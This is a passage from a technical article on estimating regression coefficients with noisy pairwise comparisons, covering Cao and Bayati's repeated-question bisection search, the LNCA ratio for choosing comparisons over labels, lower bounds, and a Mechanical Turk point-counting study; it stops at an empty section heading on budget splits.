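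Suppose a coefficient lies between −1 and 1, its true value is 0.3, and the judge never makes a mistake. The search tests a midpoint by showing the judge two options, 0.1 below and 0.1 above it. If the judge picks the upper option, the true value is in the upper half of the interval, so the search discards the lower half.

| Interval | Midpoint | Options | Choice of a perfect judge | Accuracy if γ = 0.1 |
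|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | −0.1 or 0.1 | upper | 88% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 or 0.6 | lower | 88% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 or 0.35 | upper | 73% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.275 or 0.475 | lower | 82% |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.213 or 0.413 | lower | 56% |
| 0.25 to 0.313 | 0.281 | 0.181 or 0.381 | upper | 59% |
| 0.281 to 0.313 | 0.297 | 0.197 or 0.397 | upper | 52% |

After seven comparisons, the interval runs from 0.297 to 0.313, and its midpoint is within 0.01 of the truth. In general, starting with an interval from −B to B, it takes log₂(B/ε) comparisons, rounded up, to bring the midpoint within ε of the truth.

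The last column shows how often an imperfect judge would answer correctly. This judge scores options by their absolute error and has a judge noise of 0.1. It has only an 8% chance of getting all seven answers right, and a single mistake is enough to miss the target precision. A mistake on the first question does the most damage because it discards every value above 0, so the search ends near −0.01 even if all the later answers are correct.

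### Repeating a question until the tally is clear

Cao and Bayati protect the search by asking the same question repeatedly, which they call a vertical move. The algorithm keeps a tally, adding 1 when the judge picks the upper option and subtracting 1 when the judge picks the lower one. After m answers, it accepts a direction if the tally is at least

√(2m · ln((m + 1)/η))

away from zero. The parameter η sets how cautious the test is. With η = 0.1 and 10 answers, the boundary is 9.7, so the answers have to be unanimous. Nine unanimous answers are not quite enough, because the boundary is then 9.1.

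| Answers so far | Split needed to accept a direction |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 0 |
| 14 | 13 to 1 |
| 18 | 16 to 2 |
| 100 | 69 to 31 |
| 1,000 | 568 to 432 |

The boundary rises because the algorithm checks the tally after every answer, and each check is another chance for random guesses to produce a lopsided result. If a judge guesses at random, the tally after m answers is typically about √m from zero, and the boundary grows slightly faster than √m.

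A judge who guesses at random has at most a probability η of ever crossing the boundary. The proof uses a betting argument. Someone who starts with $1 and bets on fair coin tosses has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. Whenever the tally crosses the boundary for η = 0.1, one particular betting strategy would have turned $1 into at least $10. By symmetry, a guessing judge crosses on any given side with a probability of at most 5%, and a judge who favours the better option is even less likely to cross on the wrong side. The accepted direction is therefore right at least 95% of the time. (The boundary is higher than it has to be. Stopping as soon as the betting strategy reaches $10 would give the same guarantee after seven unanimous answers.)

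The number of repeats depends on the judge's accuracy. Reaching a decision typically takes about 50 answers if the judge is right 75% of the time, 420 at 60% and 9,100 at 52.5%. Statisticians call this procedure a test of power one, because it always reaches a decision eventually unless the judge is equally likely to pick either option.

### Choosing the next question

After accepting a direction, the algorithm makes a horizontal move to a new midpoint. It keeps a probability distribution over the unknown value and always queries the median. When it accepts "up", it multiplies the density above the median by 2p and the density below it by 2(1 − p). When it accepts "down", it swaps these factors. The update weight p must be above one half but below the test's guaranteed accuracy, which is 0.95 here.

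Suppose the distribution is initially uniform from −1 to 1 and p = 0.7. The first question is about 0, and the accepted direction is up. The upper half now has a probability of 0.7 and the lower half 0.3. The new median must have 0.5 of the probability below it, so we move up from 0 to cover another 0.2. The density there is 0.7, so the median moves to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

The next table continues this example for the judge with γ = 0.1, assuming that the test accepts the right direction each time. The number of answers is how many it takes for the expected tally to reach the boundary.

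| Median | Distance from the truth | Direction | Typical number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | up | 18 |
| 0.286 | 0.014 | up | 900 |
| 0.490 | 0.190 | down | 18 |
| 0.344 | 0.044 | down | 80 |
| 0.179 | 0.121 | up | 18 |
| 0.314 | 0.014 | down | 900 |

Almost all the answers are used on the two questions closest to the truth. The medians also move back and forth more than the midpoints in ordinary bisection, because the weight of 0.7 is much lower than the actual reliability of each accepted direction. A weight of 0.9 would move the first median to 0.44, and a weight of 1 would reproduce ordinary bisection.

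A lower weight makes it easier to recover from mistakes. If the test wrongly accepts "down" on the first question, the median moves to −0.29. Two correct directions then move it to −0.08 and then to 0.15, which has the correct sign.

### Why there is a cap on repeats

Without a limit, a question very close to the truth could need an enormous number of answers, so Cao and Bayati cap the number of repeats. If the tally hasn't crossed the boundary at the cap, the algorithm stops the whole search and returns the current median as its estimate.

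It can do so because an undecided tally is evidence that the median is close to the truth. Suppose the required precision is 0.05. If the median were more than 0.05 from the truth, the judge with γ = 0.1 would be right at least 73% of the time. After 301 answers, the expected tally would be at least 139, twice the boundary of 69, and the chance that the tally was still inside the boundary would be at most about 1 in 3,000.

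In the example above, the second median, 0.286, is 0.014 from the truth. The judge is right 57% of the time at that point, and the expected tally after 301 answers is 43. The search therefore most likely reaches the cap and returns 0.286, well within the required precision, after about 320 answers in total.

For the general formula, let g be the smallest gap between the judge's share of right and wrong answers at any median more than ε from the truth. In the example, g is 0.46. The cap has to be large enough for the boundary to have fallen to at most half of g times the number of answers, and it must also be at least

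(8/g²) · ln(2K/δ),

where K is the maximum number of different medians. With δ = 0.05, the first requirement sets the cap in the example as long as K is no more than 75.

Choosing the cap therefore requires knowing how accurate the judge is near the truth. If a developer overestimates that accuracy, the cap will be too low and the search may stop too early. K is also hard to set from the theory, because its formula contains constants that Cao and Bayati don't evaluate.

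### The guarantee and its cost

If K and the cap are set as the theory requires, the estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. Stopping early at a bad median and running out of medians before getting close each have probability at most δ/2.

The total number of answers is at most K times the cap. K grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε and 1/δ, so the cap determines most of the cost. Detecting that a coin is biased by an amount b takes on the order of 1/b² tosses. At a distance ε from the truth, the judge's bias towards the right answer is on the order of ε^κ, where κ is the accuracy-decay exponent. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total cost is therefore of the order

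ε^(−2κ).

Making an estimate ten times more precise takes about 100 times as many answers when κ = 1, and about ten times as many when κ = ½. The constants can be large. For the judge with γ = 0.1 and κ = 1, tightening the precision from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the cap on answers to a single question from 301 to about 9,200.

If the judge's accuracy never falls below some fixed level above one half, the cap hardly depends on ε. The number of questions then grows only with the logarithm of 1/(δε), apart from another slowly growing factor, so making the estimate ten times more precise adds just a few questions. A judge who chooses by absolute error can't maintain such a minimum accuracy.

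The search also needs fewer medians when its starting distribution puts more probability near the truth. Cao and Bayati suggest refitting the first-stage model to resampled labels and using the spread of the resulting estimates as the starting distribution.

### Several coefficients and real items

A real model usually has several coefficients to correct, and the judge compares predictions rather than coefficients. If a car has a range score of 1 and every other feature is zero, its predicted value equals the range coefficient and the search works as before, but few real cars have features like these.

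Changing one coefficient at a time doesn't work with ordinary items. In the earlier example, a car's value is 2 times its range score plus 3 times its charging score. A wrong charging coefficient distorts the range coefficient, just as leaving out charging did. If the charging coefficient is set to 2 instead of 3, a judge comparing predictions for a car that scores 1 on both features would push the range coefficient to 3 instead of 2.

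Cao and Bayati therefore search for the right prediction for each item before calculating the coefficients. If s coefficients need correcting, they choose s items such that no item's feature list is a weighted sum of the others. The predictions for these items give s equations, which they solve for the s coefficients.

For example, car A scores (1, 0) on range and charging, and car B scores (1, 1). Their true values are 2 and 5. If the searches return 2.1 and 4.9, car A gives a range coefficient of 2.1, and subtracting this from car B's value gives a charging coefficient of 2.8. The published procedure does the same calculation with the Gram–Schmidt process, which removes from each item's features the part that earlier items already cover.

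The choice of items matters because nearly parallel feature lists magnify errors. Suppose the firm uses car C, with scores of (1, 1), and car D, with scores of (1, 1.1). Their true values are 5 and 5.3, but the searches return 5.1 and 5.2, so each is again off by 0.1.

| Items | Predictions found | Estimated coefficients (truth: 2 and 3) | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0) and B (1, 1) | 2.1 and 4.9 | 2.1 and 2.8 | 0.22 |
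| C (1, 1) and D (1, 1.1) | 5.1 and 5.2 | 4.1 and 1.0 | 2.90 |

The difference between cars C and D is a charging score of 0.1, so dividing by it multiplies any error in the difference between their values by ten. In general,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ √s · (largest prediction error) / σ_min(Z).

Here Z is the table of item features, with one row per item. Its smallest singular value, σ_min(Z), is near zero when the rows are nearly parallel. It is 0.62 for cars A and B and 0.049 for C and D.

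A small σ_min requires every prediction to be more precise, which multiplies the number of comparisons by σ_min^(−2κ). With κ = 1, cars C and D need about 160 times as many comparisons as A and B for the same guarantee. Since σ_min depends only on the features, one can check it before asking any questions.

Each search must also fail with probability at most δ/s, so that all of them succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. The first stage can also fail with probability δ, so the whole procedure succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The searches don't depend on each other's results, so different judges could run them at the same time.

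### From noisy channels to human judges

The idea of asking at the median comes from communication theory. In 1963 Michael Horstein proposed a way to send a number over a noisy channel when the sender can see what the receiver gets. Each transmitted bit indicates whether the number is above or below the median of the receiver's current distribution. This is probabilistic bisection with one answer per question, and it assumes that every bit has the same known chance of being wrong. Burnashev and Zigangirov analysed a version with a finite set of positions in 1974. Computer scientists now study the problem as noisy binary search. *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (2026) cites the 1974 paper and Elwyn Berlekamp's 1964 thesis on coding with feedback, and *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) cites Karp and Kleinberg's *Noisy Binary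 Search and Its Applications* (2007).

A fixed error rate is unrealistic when questions get harder near the truth. In *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016; journal version 2019) removed that assumption by repeating each question until a test of power one reaches a decision. They proved that the distance between the median and the truth shrinks exponentially with the number of different questions. The error falls much more slowly with the total number of answers, T. It falls almost as fast as 1/√T if the judge's margin over chance is at least proportional to the distance from the truth.

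That rate applies to a weighted average of all the medians. Medians that took more answers get more weight, because a question that takes many answers is probably close to the truth. Frazier and colleagues also describe a simpler average, in which each median's weight is its number of answers. It did well in simulations but has no proof. Applied to the six medians in the earlier table, it gives 0.300, compared with 0.314 for the last median alone. This accuracy is partly luck, because the two hardest questions happened to lie equally far on either side of the truth.

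The established alternative, stochastic approximation, takes a step in the direction of each noisy answer and makes the steps smaller over time. It achieves the full 1/√T rate, which the repeated test can't match when the margin over chance shrinks at least in proportion to the distance. However, a bad choice of step sizes can make stochastic approximation much slower.

Cao and Bayati build on this work by adding the cap, the exponent κ and the extension to several coefficients. They also state how many answers are enough for a given precision, whereas Frazier and colleagues studied the rate as the number of answers goes to infinity. But their method requires more knowledge of the judge than the uncapped test, which works without any estimate of the judge's accuracy.

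### Can any method do with fewer answers?

For a single unknown value, no method can improve on the exponent in ε^(−2κ). Castro and Nowak proved this in 2007 for the closely related problem of finding the threshold between two classes from noisy labels. Ramdas, Póczos and colleagues restate the result in *An Analysis of Active Learning With Uniform Feature Noise* (2015). In their notation, the best possible error after n answers is of order n^(−1/(2k−2)), where k − 1 corresponds to κ, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−2κ) answers. *Information-based complexity, feedback and dynamics in convex programming* (2010) derives the same limit more simply.

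Two possible true values a distance ε apart produce nearly the same answers. For any midpoint the method asks about, the probability of an "up" answer differs between the two cases by at most order ε^κ. Telling them apart therefore takes on the order of ε^(−2κ) answers.

The same results show that choosing questions one at a time reduces the number of answers needed. If the midpoints are instead chosen at random in advance, the number rises to the order of ε^(−(2κ+1)). For a precision of 0.01, that is 100 times as many answers, ignoring constants.

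The limit leaves plenty of room to improve the constants. If we knew that the judge followed the logistic formula with γ = 0.1, we could fit that formula to the answers. About 400 answers to questions near the truth would then be enough for a precision of 0.01 with 95% probability, compared with a cap of 9,200 for one question in Cao and Bayati's method. Their method is safer if the formula is wrong, because it needs only a lower bound on the judge's accuracy. (The crowdfunding experiment, described later, compares their approach with a preference model fitted to a whole batch of answers.)

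Repeating questions is also wasteful when the judge's accuracy is constant and known. For a judge who is right 75% of the time, the repeated test takes about 50 answers for each median. Horstein's method asks each question once and uses p = 0.75 as the update weight. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a lower bound on the number of answers needed to find one of n positions with such a judge. For 100 positions (a precision of 0.01 between −1 and 1) and a failure probability of 5%, the bound's main terms add up to about 44 answers for the entire search. This figure is approximate because the bound is exact only for very long lists. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tightened the lower bounds for search and several other tasks when the failure probability or the judge's error rate is very small. Most of its bounds match the best known methods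 up to a constant factor.

Less is known about the case with several unknowns. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied a judge who compares two complete settings of s dials, as when someone tries out a hearing aid and says which setting sounds better. If the judge's errors follow Thurstone's model, the best setting found after T comparisons can still fall short of the optimum by about √(s/T). Their algorithm guarantees a shortfall of at most about s · √(s/T), which leaves a gap of up to a factor of s between the two bounds. They also proved that replacing the comparisons with noisy numerical scores for each setting can't make the shortfall shrink at a faster rate as T grows.

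This limit doesn't apply directly to Cao and Bayati's method. Jamieson and colleagues measure the shortfall in quality, which near the optimum is proportional to the squared distance from it. A shortfall of 1/√T therefore corresponds to a distance of T^(−1/4), which shrinks more slowly than the T^(−1/2) that Cao and Bayati achieve with κ = 1. The rates differ because the proof by Jamieson and colleagues allows only options inside a region that shrinks as T grows, whereas Cao and Bayati keep their two options a fixed distance apart, which makes them easier to distinguish.

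The total number of answers needed for s coefficients, given earlier as s^(1+κ)/ε^(2κ), also holds for real items if they are well chosen. Cao and Bayati don't prove that this dependence on s is the best possible, and they leave open whether a search that adjusts all the coefficients together could do better.

### Repeated answers are rarely independent

All these guarantees for repeated questions assume that answers to the same question are independent. This is reasonable for the computer simulations that Frazier and colleagues had in mind, where each run draws new random numbers. But a person who has just chosen $41,000 over $52,000 will probably choose $41,000 again, from memory or for the same reasons as before.

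Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of answering a particular question correctly the first time, and then always repeats that answer. Ten answers contain no more information than one, but the tally still crosses the boundary after the tenth, so the accepted direction is wrong 40% of the time instead of at most 5%.

The cap also fails when a judge repeats the same answer. At the true value, independent answers would split about evenly, so the tally would probably reach the cap and the algorithm would stop. Repeated answers produce a unanimous tally even there, so the search moves away from the true value. The distribution can also become concentrated around a wrong value if the accepted directions are right less often than the update weight implies.

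The obvious remedy is to ask a different person each time. In the example with a precision of 0.05, that could take more than 300 people for one coefficient, and a precision of 0.01 could take thousands. The same people can help with several coefficients as long as each person answers only once per item. The overall guarantee adds up the failure probabilities of the separate searches, so it doesn't require them to be independent.

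A language model that samples its answers at random comes closer to meeting the assumption, because each run with the same prompt is an independent draw. But over many runs, the tally will favour whichever option the model gives most often. If that option is wrong, further repeats only increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong direction.

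## When is a comparison worth more than another label?

A comparison is worth more than a label when the judge's errors are small compared with the label noise. How small they must be depends on the judge's accuracy near the truth, the number of coefficients to correct and the items the judge sees. Cao and Bayati propose using the label-noise-to-comparison-accuracy (LNCA) ratio to choose between a comparison and a label.

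Whether a comparison is worth more than another label depends on how large the errors are in each kind of judgement. Two labels are enough to work out a comparison, but the labels can't be recovered from it. By the data processing inequality, processing data can't add information about whatever the data describe, so a comparison derived from two labels can't be more informative than the labels themselves. Shah and colleagues argue that this rule doesn't apply here, because their experiments suggest that people don't compare two items by first rating each one.

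### Deriving the LNCA condition

Suppose a developer wants all s relevant coefficients within a distance ε of their true values, and can buy either labels or comparisons. With n labels, the error of Lasso is at most about σ√(s · log d / n). Setting this equal to ε and dropping the logarithm gives the number of labels needed:

σ²s / ε².

The search described in the previous section needs about s^(1+κ)/ε^(2κ) comparisons. Comparisons therefore need fewer answers when

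s^(1+κ) / ε^(2κ) < σ²s / ε².

Multiplying both sides by ε² and dividing them by s^(1+κ) gives the LNCA condition:

σ² / s^κ > ε^(2−2κ).

The left side is the LNCA ratio. It is large when labels are noisy, when few features matter, and when the judge stays accurate near the truth. The table gives the smallest label noise that satisfies the condition with 10 relevant features.

| κ | σ needed for ε = 0.1 | σ needed for ε = 0.01 |
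|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| ½ | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

When κ = 0, the condition becomes σ > ε, so a comparison is worth more than another label whenever the required precision ε is finer than the typical error σ of a single label. This is nearly always the case.

When κ is between 0 and 1, the number of labels needed grows faster than the number of comparisons as the required precision gets finer. If κ is ½, making the estimate ten times more precise takes 100 times as many labels but only ten times as many comparisons. Comparisons therefore become the better choice eventually at any level of label noise, but perhaps only at a precision finer than anyone needs.

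With κ = 1, the condition becomes σ² > s, which doesn't depend on the precision ε. The number of answers each method needs grows with 1/ε², so a method that needs twice as many answers as the other at a precision of 0.1 also needs twice as many at 0.001.

This last case deserves the most attention because it covers judges who score predictions by their absolute error, such as the manager who prices electric vehicles. Finer precision gives these judges no reason to switch to comparisons.

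### How κ could be below 1

The earlier argument for κ = 1 relies on the judge's random errors following a smooth, bell-shaped distribution. Jamieson and colleagues show that other distributions can produce a lower exponent. In their model, a judge perceives each option's quality with a random error and picks the option that seems better. Normally distributed errors give κ = 1, while a spikier distribution, in which errors are usually tiny but occasionally large, can give any κ between 0 and 1. (Their exponent is κ + 1.) A judge with spikier errors usually gets even close calls right, and the occasional large error hardly depends on how close the call is.

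Spiky errors would make labels more useful too. If most labels were almost exact and a few were far off, their median would approach the truth faster than their average, at the same rate as comparisons with the same κ. The estimate of σ²s/ε² labels assumes a method based on squared errors, which doesn't take advantage of spiky noise. So comparisons become more efficient relative to labels as precision improves only if the judge's errors are spikier than the label noise. If both have the same shape, the developer may only need a better way of combining the labels.

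### The missing judge noise

The condition σ² > s is incomplete because changing the units can change whether it holds. If label noise is $5,000 and six features matter, s is 6, but σ² is 25 when prices are in thousands of dollars and 25 million when they are in dollars. The ratio leaves out the judge noise, γ, which Cao and Bayati's full formula includes as part of a constant.

For the absolute-error judge, we can restore it exactly. Near the truth, this judge's accuracy is about ½ + r/(2γ), where r is the distance from the midpoint to the true value. A standard calculation of statistical information then shows that one such answer tells us as much about the true value as one label with a standard deviation of γ. When there is a single value to estimate, a comparison is therefore worth

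(σ/γ)²

labels. With label noise of $5,000 and judge noise of $2,000, a comparison is worth 6.25 labels. If the judge noise were $10,000, it would be worth a quarter of a label.

This is the most a comparison can be worth, and only if the method uses every answer efficiently. Cao and Bayati's search is less efficient. In the earlier example with γ = 0.1 and a precision of 0.01, it allows up to 9,200 answers to a single question. For 9,200 labels to give only that precision, the label noise would have to be about 0.49, roughly five times the judge noise.

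### The number of features matters less than the ratio suggests

The ratio also implies that comparisons become less attractive as more features matter. With κ = 1, ten relevant features require ten times the label variance that one feature does.

A typical labelled item has many non-zero features, so one label provides information about all the coefficients at once. After n labels, each coefficient has a squared error of about σ²/n, assuming uncorrelated features with a variance of 1. In the derivation of the ratio, each comparison concerns an item with only one non-zero feature, so it helps estimate only one coefficient. If the judges give n answers, each coefficient gets n/s of them.

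The disadvantage therefore comes from using items with only one non-zero feature, not from using comparisons. Labels for such items would have the same problem, and judges could also compare predictions for items that combine several features. Suppose two features matter, with scores measured from the average so that they can be negative, and the search finds each prediction to within 0.1.

| Items | How the coefficients follow from the predictions | Largest distance from the truth |
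|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | each prediction is a coefficient | 0.14 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | half the sum and half the difference | 0.10 |

The smallest singular value σ_min(Z) is √s instead of 1 for s items of the second kind, whose feature lists are at right angles to each other. Each prediction then needs a precision of only ε instead of ε/√s, by the error formula in the previous section. The total effort falls from s^(1+κ)/ε^(2κ) to s/ε^(2κ), and the condition no longer depends on s.

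For the electric-vehicle firm with six relevant features, a comparison that is worth 6.25 labels when estimating a single value is worth about one label if every car compared has only one non-zero feature, and about six if the cars are well chosen. Finding such cars gets harder as the number of relevant features grows, and picking them at random is worse than using one feature at a time. For example, ten items with random, normally distributed features typically have a σ_min well below 1.

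### Other costs the ratio omits

Dropping the logarithms removes a factor of log d, about 7 for 1,000 features, from the number of labels needed. A developer who refits the selected features by least squares avoids most of that factor anyway. The logarithms dropped from the number of comparisons come from the repeated test and the number of medians, and the search can't avoid them.

The ratio also leaves out the labels that the first stage uses to find the relevant features. Their number doesn't depend on ε, so at a fine enough precision they become a small part of the total. At a coarse precision they may be most of it, and may already be enough to estimate the coefficients well. If the developer already has those labels, only the price of the next answer matters.

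Finally, the ratio doesn't account for any difference in cost between a label and a comparison. If a label costs three times as much, comparisons can break even at a third of the label variance they would need if the costs were equal.

### Tests on simulated data

Cao and Bayati tested the condition on a linear model with 100 features, 10 of which had non-zero coefficients drawn from a uniform distribution. The simulated judge had noise γ = 1 and perceived a utility gap of r^κ between the two options. They varied κ from 0 to 0.95 and repeated each simulation 30 times.

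The first stage fitted Lasso to a number of labels proportional to σ² log d. The second stage collected comparisons until it reached a precision of 0.1. Cao and Bayati added up the labels and comparisons, gave Lasso alone that many labels, and compared the two methods' errors. The methods did equally well at the value of κ where the median ratio of their errors was 1, and the two-stage method did better at any lower value. At κ = 0, its error was close to zero relative to Lasso's.

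The table below puts those break-even points into the LNCA condition, a calculation Cao and Bayati don't do. If the condition were exact, its two sides would be equal at each point.

| Label noise σ | Break-even κ | Judge's accuracy 0.1 from the truth | Left side ÷ right side, ε = 0.1 | Left side ÷ right side, ε = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 65% | 25 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 60% | 25 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 56% | 28 | 13 |

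The break-even points move in the direction the theory predicts. At a distance of 0.1, the judge has to be right 65% of the time to be worth consulting when σ = 1, but only 56% of the time when σ = 5.

Cao and Bayati say that they set the precision to 0.1 "along each dimension", but ε in the condition is the total distance from the truth. Ten coefficients that are each off by 0.1 are a total distance of 0.32 from the truth. With ε = 0.32, the ratio of the left side to the right side rises from 4 to 13 across the three points, so it doesn't suggest a stable hidden constant. With ε = 0.1, the left side is 25 to 28 times the right side at all three points, which would suggest that comparisons are worth more than labels once the condition's threshold is exceeded about 25 times over.

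Both columns assume that σ is a standard deviation, as it is everywhere else in their work, but they call it a variance when describing this experiment. If σ is a variance, the factors are 25, 13 and 6 for ε = 0.1, and 4, 3 and 2.5 for ε = 0.32. The simulations therefore support the direction of the condition but don't establish a constant that a developer could rely on.

Further simulations varied the judge noise, which the ratio omits. With σ = 2, comparisons broke even at a κ of about 0.5 for γ = 0.8, 0.4 for γ = 1 and 0.3 for γ = 1.1. For ε = 0.1, the left side of the condition has to be about 13, 25 and 50 times the right side at these points. The requirement is therefore about four times as strict at γ = 1.1 as at γ = 0.8, whereas the theory predicts a little less than twice, because there it grows with γ². The break-even points are approximate, so the factor of four is rough, but two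 judges with the same κ can clearly differ a lot in value.

Cao and Bayati also raised the number of relevant features from 10 to 20 and then 50, and the break-even κ fell each time. This agrees with the condition. But the simulated search corrected one coefficient at a time, so the result doesn't show whether well-chosen items would remove the disadvantage.

Lasso was also a fairly weak baseline. Its penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero, and this bias can be a large part of the error once the noise has averaged out. Selecting features with Lasso and then refitting their coefficients by least squares would probably have moved the break-even points in favour of labels.

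### Counting points on Mechanical Turk

To get realistic values for σ and κ, Cao and Bayati asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk how many points a square contained. One group typed in a number. The other saw two numbers and picked the one closer to the truth. In one question, the square had 32 points and the options were 55 and 35. In a harder one, the square had 36 points and the options were 45 and 25, which are off by 9 and 11. There were 50 tasks, and the two groups gave 500 answers in total.

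The label noise is the typical difference between a worker's number and the true one. For the comparisons, Cao and Bayati assumed that

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ · r^κ)),

where r is again the distance from the midpoint to the truth and λ combines the judge noise with the size of the utility gap. They tried many values of λ and κ and kept the pair that made the workers' choices most probable. They repeated the estimation on 500 random resamples of the data.

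| Quantity | Mean estimate | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.328 | 0.061 | 0.25 |
| λ | 0.132 | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| σ | 29.7 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

Cao and Bayati then simulated both methods with the mean estimates, running 100 repetitions at each level of precision. For the same number of answers, the two-stage method's median error was 16% of the label-only error at a precision of 0.3%, and 45% at 4.3%. Errors in label-based estimates fall with the square root of the number of labels, so the label-only method would need about 39 times as many labels to match the two-stage method in the first case and five times as many in the second. Cao and Bayati conclude that one comparison in this task is worth at least several direct estimates, and that this advantage doesn't depend on their modelling assumptions.

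That conclusion is too strong, because no worker took part in the second stage. Each question in the search depends on earlier answers, and Cao and Bayati considered this too complex and expensive to run on Mechanical Turk. The simulated judge follows the fitted formula exactly and never repeats an answer from memory. The 16% and 45% therefore show what would happen if the formula were right.

Under the mean estimates, workers were not very good at comparing. For the square with 32 points, the formula gives them only a 58% chance of choosing 35 over 55, although 35 is off by 3 and 55 by 23. If label noise is normally distributed, a single label would fall on the correct side of the midpoint 67% of the time. By this calculation, comparisons are more accurate than labels used in this way only when the midpoint is within about four points of the truth. The large advantage in the simulation thus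 comes from questions whose midpoint is very close to the truth.

The study had no data on questions whose midpoints were as close to the truth as the finest precision requires. The number of points and the options in the published examples are whole numbers, so a midpoint between two options is either exactly right or off by at least half a point. It isn't clear what the 0.3% is a percentage of. Even if it means 0.3 points, the simulation relies on accuracies at distances smaller than any the workers could have faced. The formula gives an accuracy of 52% there, and at that accuracy the repeated test typically takes about 12,000 answers to settle one question.

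The value of κ is also very uncertain. The range within two standard deviations of 0.328 runs from below 0 to about 0.8. With λ fixed, raising κ by one standard deviation means that reaching a precision of 0.01 takes about ten times as many comparisons, and lowering it by the same amount means it takes about a tenth as many. The data are consistent both with a judge who hardly loses accuracy near the truth and with one close to the κ = 1 case, where comparisons have no growing advantage over labels.

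The estimate of label noise has a smaller statistical error, but its meaning is unclear. A standard deviation of 29.7 is large when the published examples have 32 and 36 points. Some workers may have typed wild guesses, in which case the median label would have been much more accurate than that figure suggests. The formula for σ also measures each answer's distance from the truth, so it mixes random errors with any shared tendency to guess too low or too high. The simulation treated all of this error as random noise, which averages out with enough labels. A shared tendency wouldn't average out, so in that respect the simulation favoured labels.

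### Estimating the value of a comparison from a pilot

Cao and Bayati suggest estimating σ and κ from a small pilot before spending the whole budget. The label noise σ can be estimated from the spread of the labels around the first-stage predictions, or from a small set of items with known values. The first method overestimates σ if the first-stage model is poor, because it counts the model's errors as label noise. With known values and roughly normal errors, 50 labels are enough to estimate σ to within about 10%.

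Estimating κ takes far more data. In the Mechanical Turk study, the fitted accuracy rises from 53% when the midpoint is 1 point from the truth to 58% when it is 13 points away. κ depends on this difference of 5 percentage points. If a pilot asked 125 questions at each distance, chance alone would typically change the difference by about 6 percentage points. Reducing that error to 1 percentage point would take about 10,000 comparisons in total.

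Cao and Bayati argue that a rough estimate is often enough, particularly if comparisons are cheap. That is reasonable when the ratio is far from the threshold. But in their simulations, the hidden constant could be anywhere from about 2 to 50, depending on the judge noise and how σ and ε are interpreted. A ratio above the threshold therefore answers the question only if it is well over 50 times the threshold.

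It is easier to measure the judge's accuracy directly at the precision that matters. Suppose the judge is right with probability p when the midpoint is ε from the truth. The number of comparisons needed to tell which side the truth is on is then proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², and the number of labels is proportional to (σ/ε)². For a single value, one comparison is therefore worth about

(σ · (2p − 1) / ε)²

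labels. If the label noise is $5,000, the required precision is $500 and the manager is right 62% of the time at that distance, a comparison is worth about six labels. The break-even accuracy is 55%.

A pilot of 100 such questions would measure the 62% with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which puts the value of a comparison between 2 and 11 labels. That range is wide, but it is enough to suggest that comparisons are the better choice. The pilot needs items whose true values are known, and each question should go to a different person, or at least no question should be repeated.

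### When the answers take another form

These calculations assume that a label is a number on a continuous scale. Many labels are coarser, such as ratings from one to five stars. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) shows that a fine-grained ranking takes far fewer comparisons than such ratings, even if nobody makes a mistake. Two items that both deserve four stars get the same rating however many careful people rate them, but a single comparison can show which is better. The result doesn't cover continuous scales, where other researchers have found that numerical answers can do better than comparisons.

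The value of a comparison also depends on its purpose. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study how to find the best few items in a large pool, such as job applicants, using both thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and pairwise comparisons. They argue that ratings are more useful at first because they quickly show which items are roughly good, while comparing random pairs wastes many answers on items that have no chance of being selected. Once only the strongest candidates remain, comparisons are better at separating them. In simulations, their method of combining the two beat the few existing alternatives.

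A price model needs information about the average quality of the whole pool, but this selection problem doesn't, because raising every item's quality by the same amount doesn't change which ones are best. Ratings contain information about that average, so Goldberger and Rudi had to make sure that their method gave no credit for that information.

The value of one more answer can also change as answers accumulate. In the image-caption experiments described earlier, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* reports that a model trained on comparisons did best with about 7,500 of them, reaching a correlation of 0.877, and did not improve with as many as 62,000. A model trained on ratings reached 0.905 with 7,500 ratings and 0.908 with 11,200. However, the researchers generated the comparisons from the existing ratings, so many of the extra pairs probably repeated information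 the model already had. New judgements from people might have continued to help.

Judges can also say how much better one option is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), people compared two chatbot responses and stated how much they would pay to get the better one. A model trained on these amounts had a mean squared error 56% lower than one trained on the choices alone. If error is inversely proportional to the number of answers, that is equivalent to having 2.3 times as many plain comparisons. Participants estimated that naming an amount took only 6% to 10% longer. That estimate is anecdotal, but it suggests that a developer already planning to collect comparisons should also test whether judges can give a useful number with each one.

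Asking people for more information in each answer doesn't always save time. *Beyond Labels* (2026) tested questions that ask people to choose from, or rank, a set of words by sentiment. Selecting from ten words reduced the model's error more per answer than selecting from three, but less per minute, because people took longer to answer. Ranking all ten words did save time, though less than one would expect from the number of answers alone.

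## How should a fixed budget be split between labels and comparisons?

The best split depends on how much more a label costs than a comparison and on how much uncertainty a comparison removes. Cheap comparisons can make a budget go further, but they seldom replace labels entirely.

The LNCA ratio treats labels and comparisons as equally expensive. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) accounts for their prices with a method called Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL).

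### How PCAL decides what to buy

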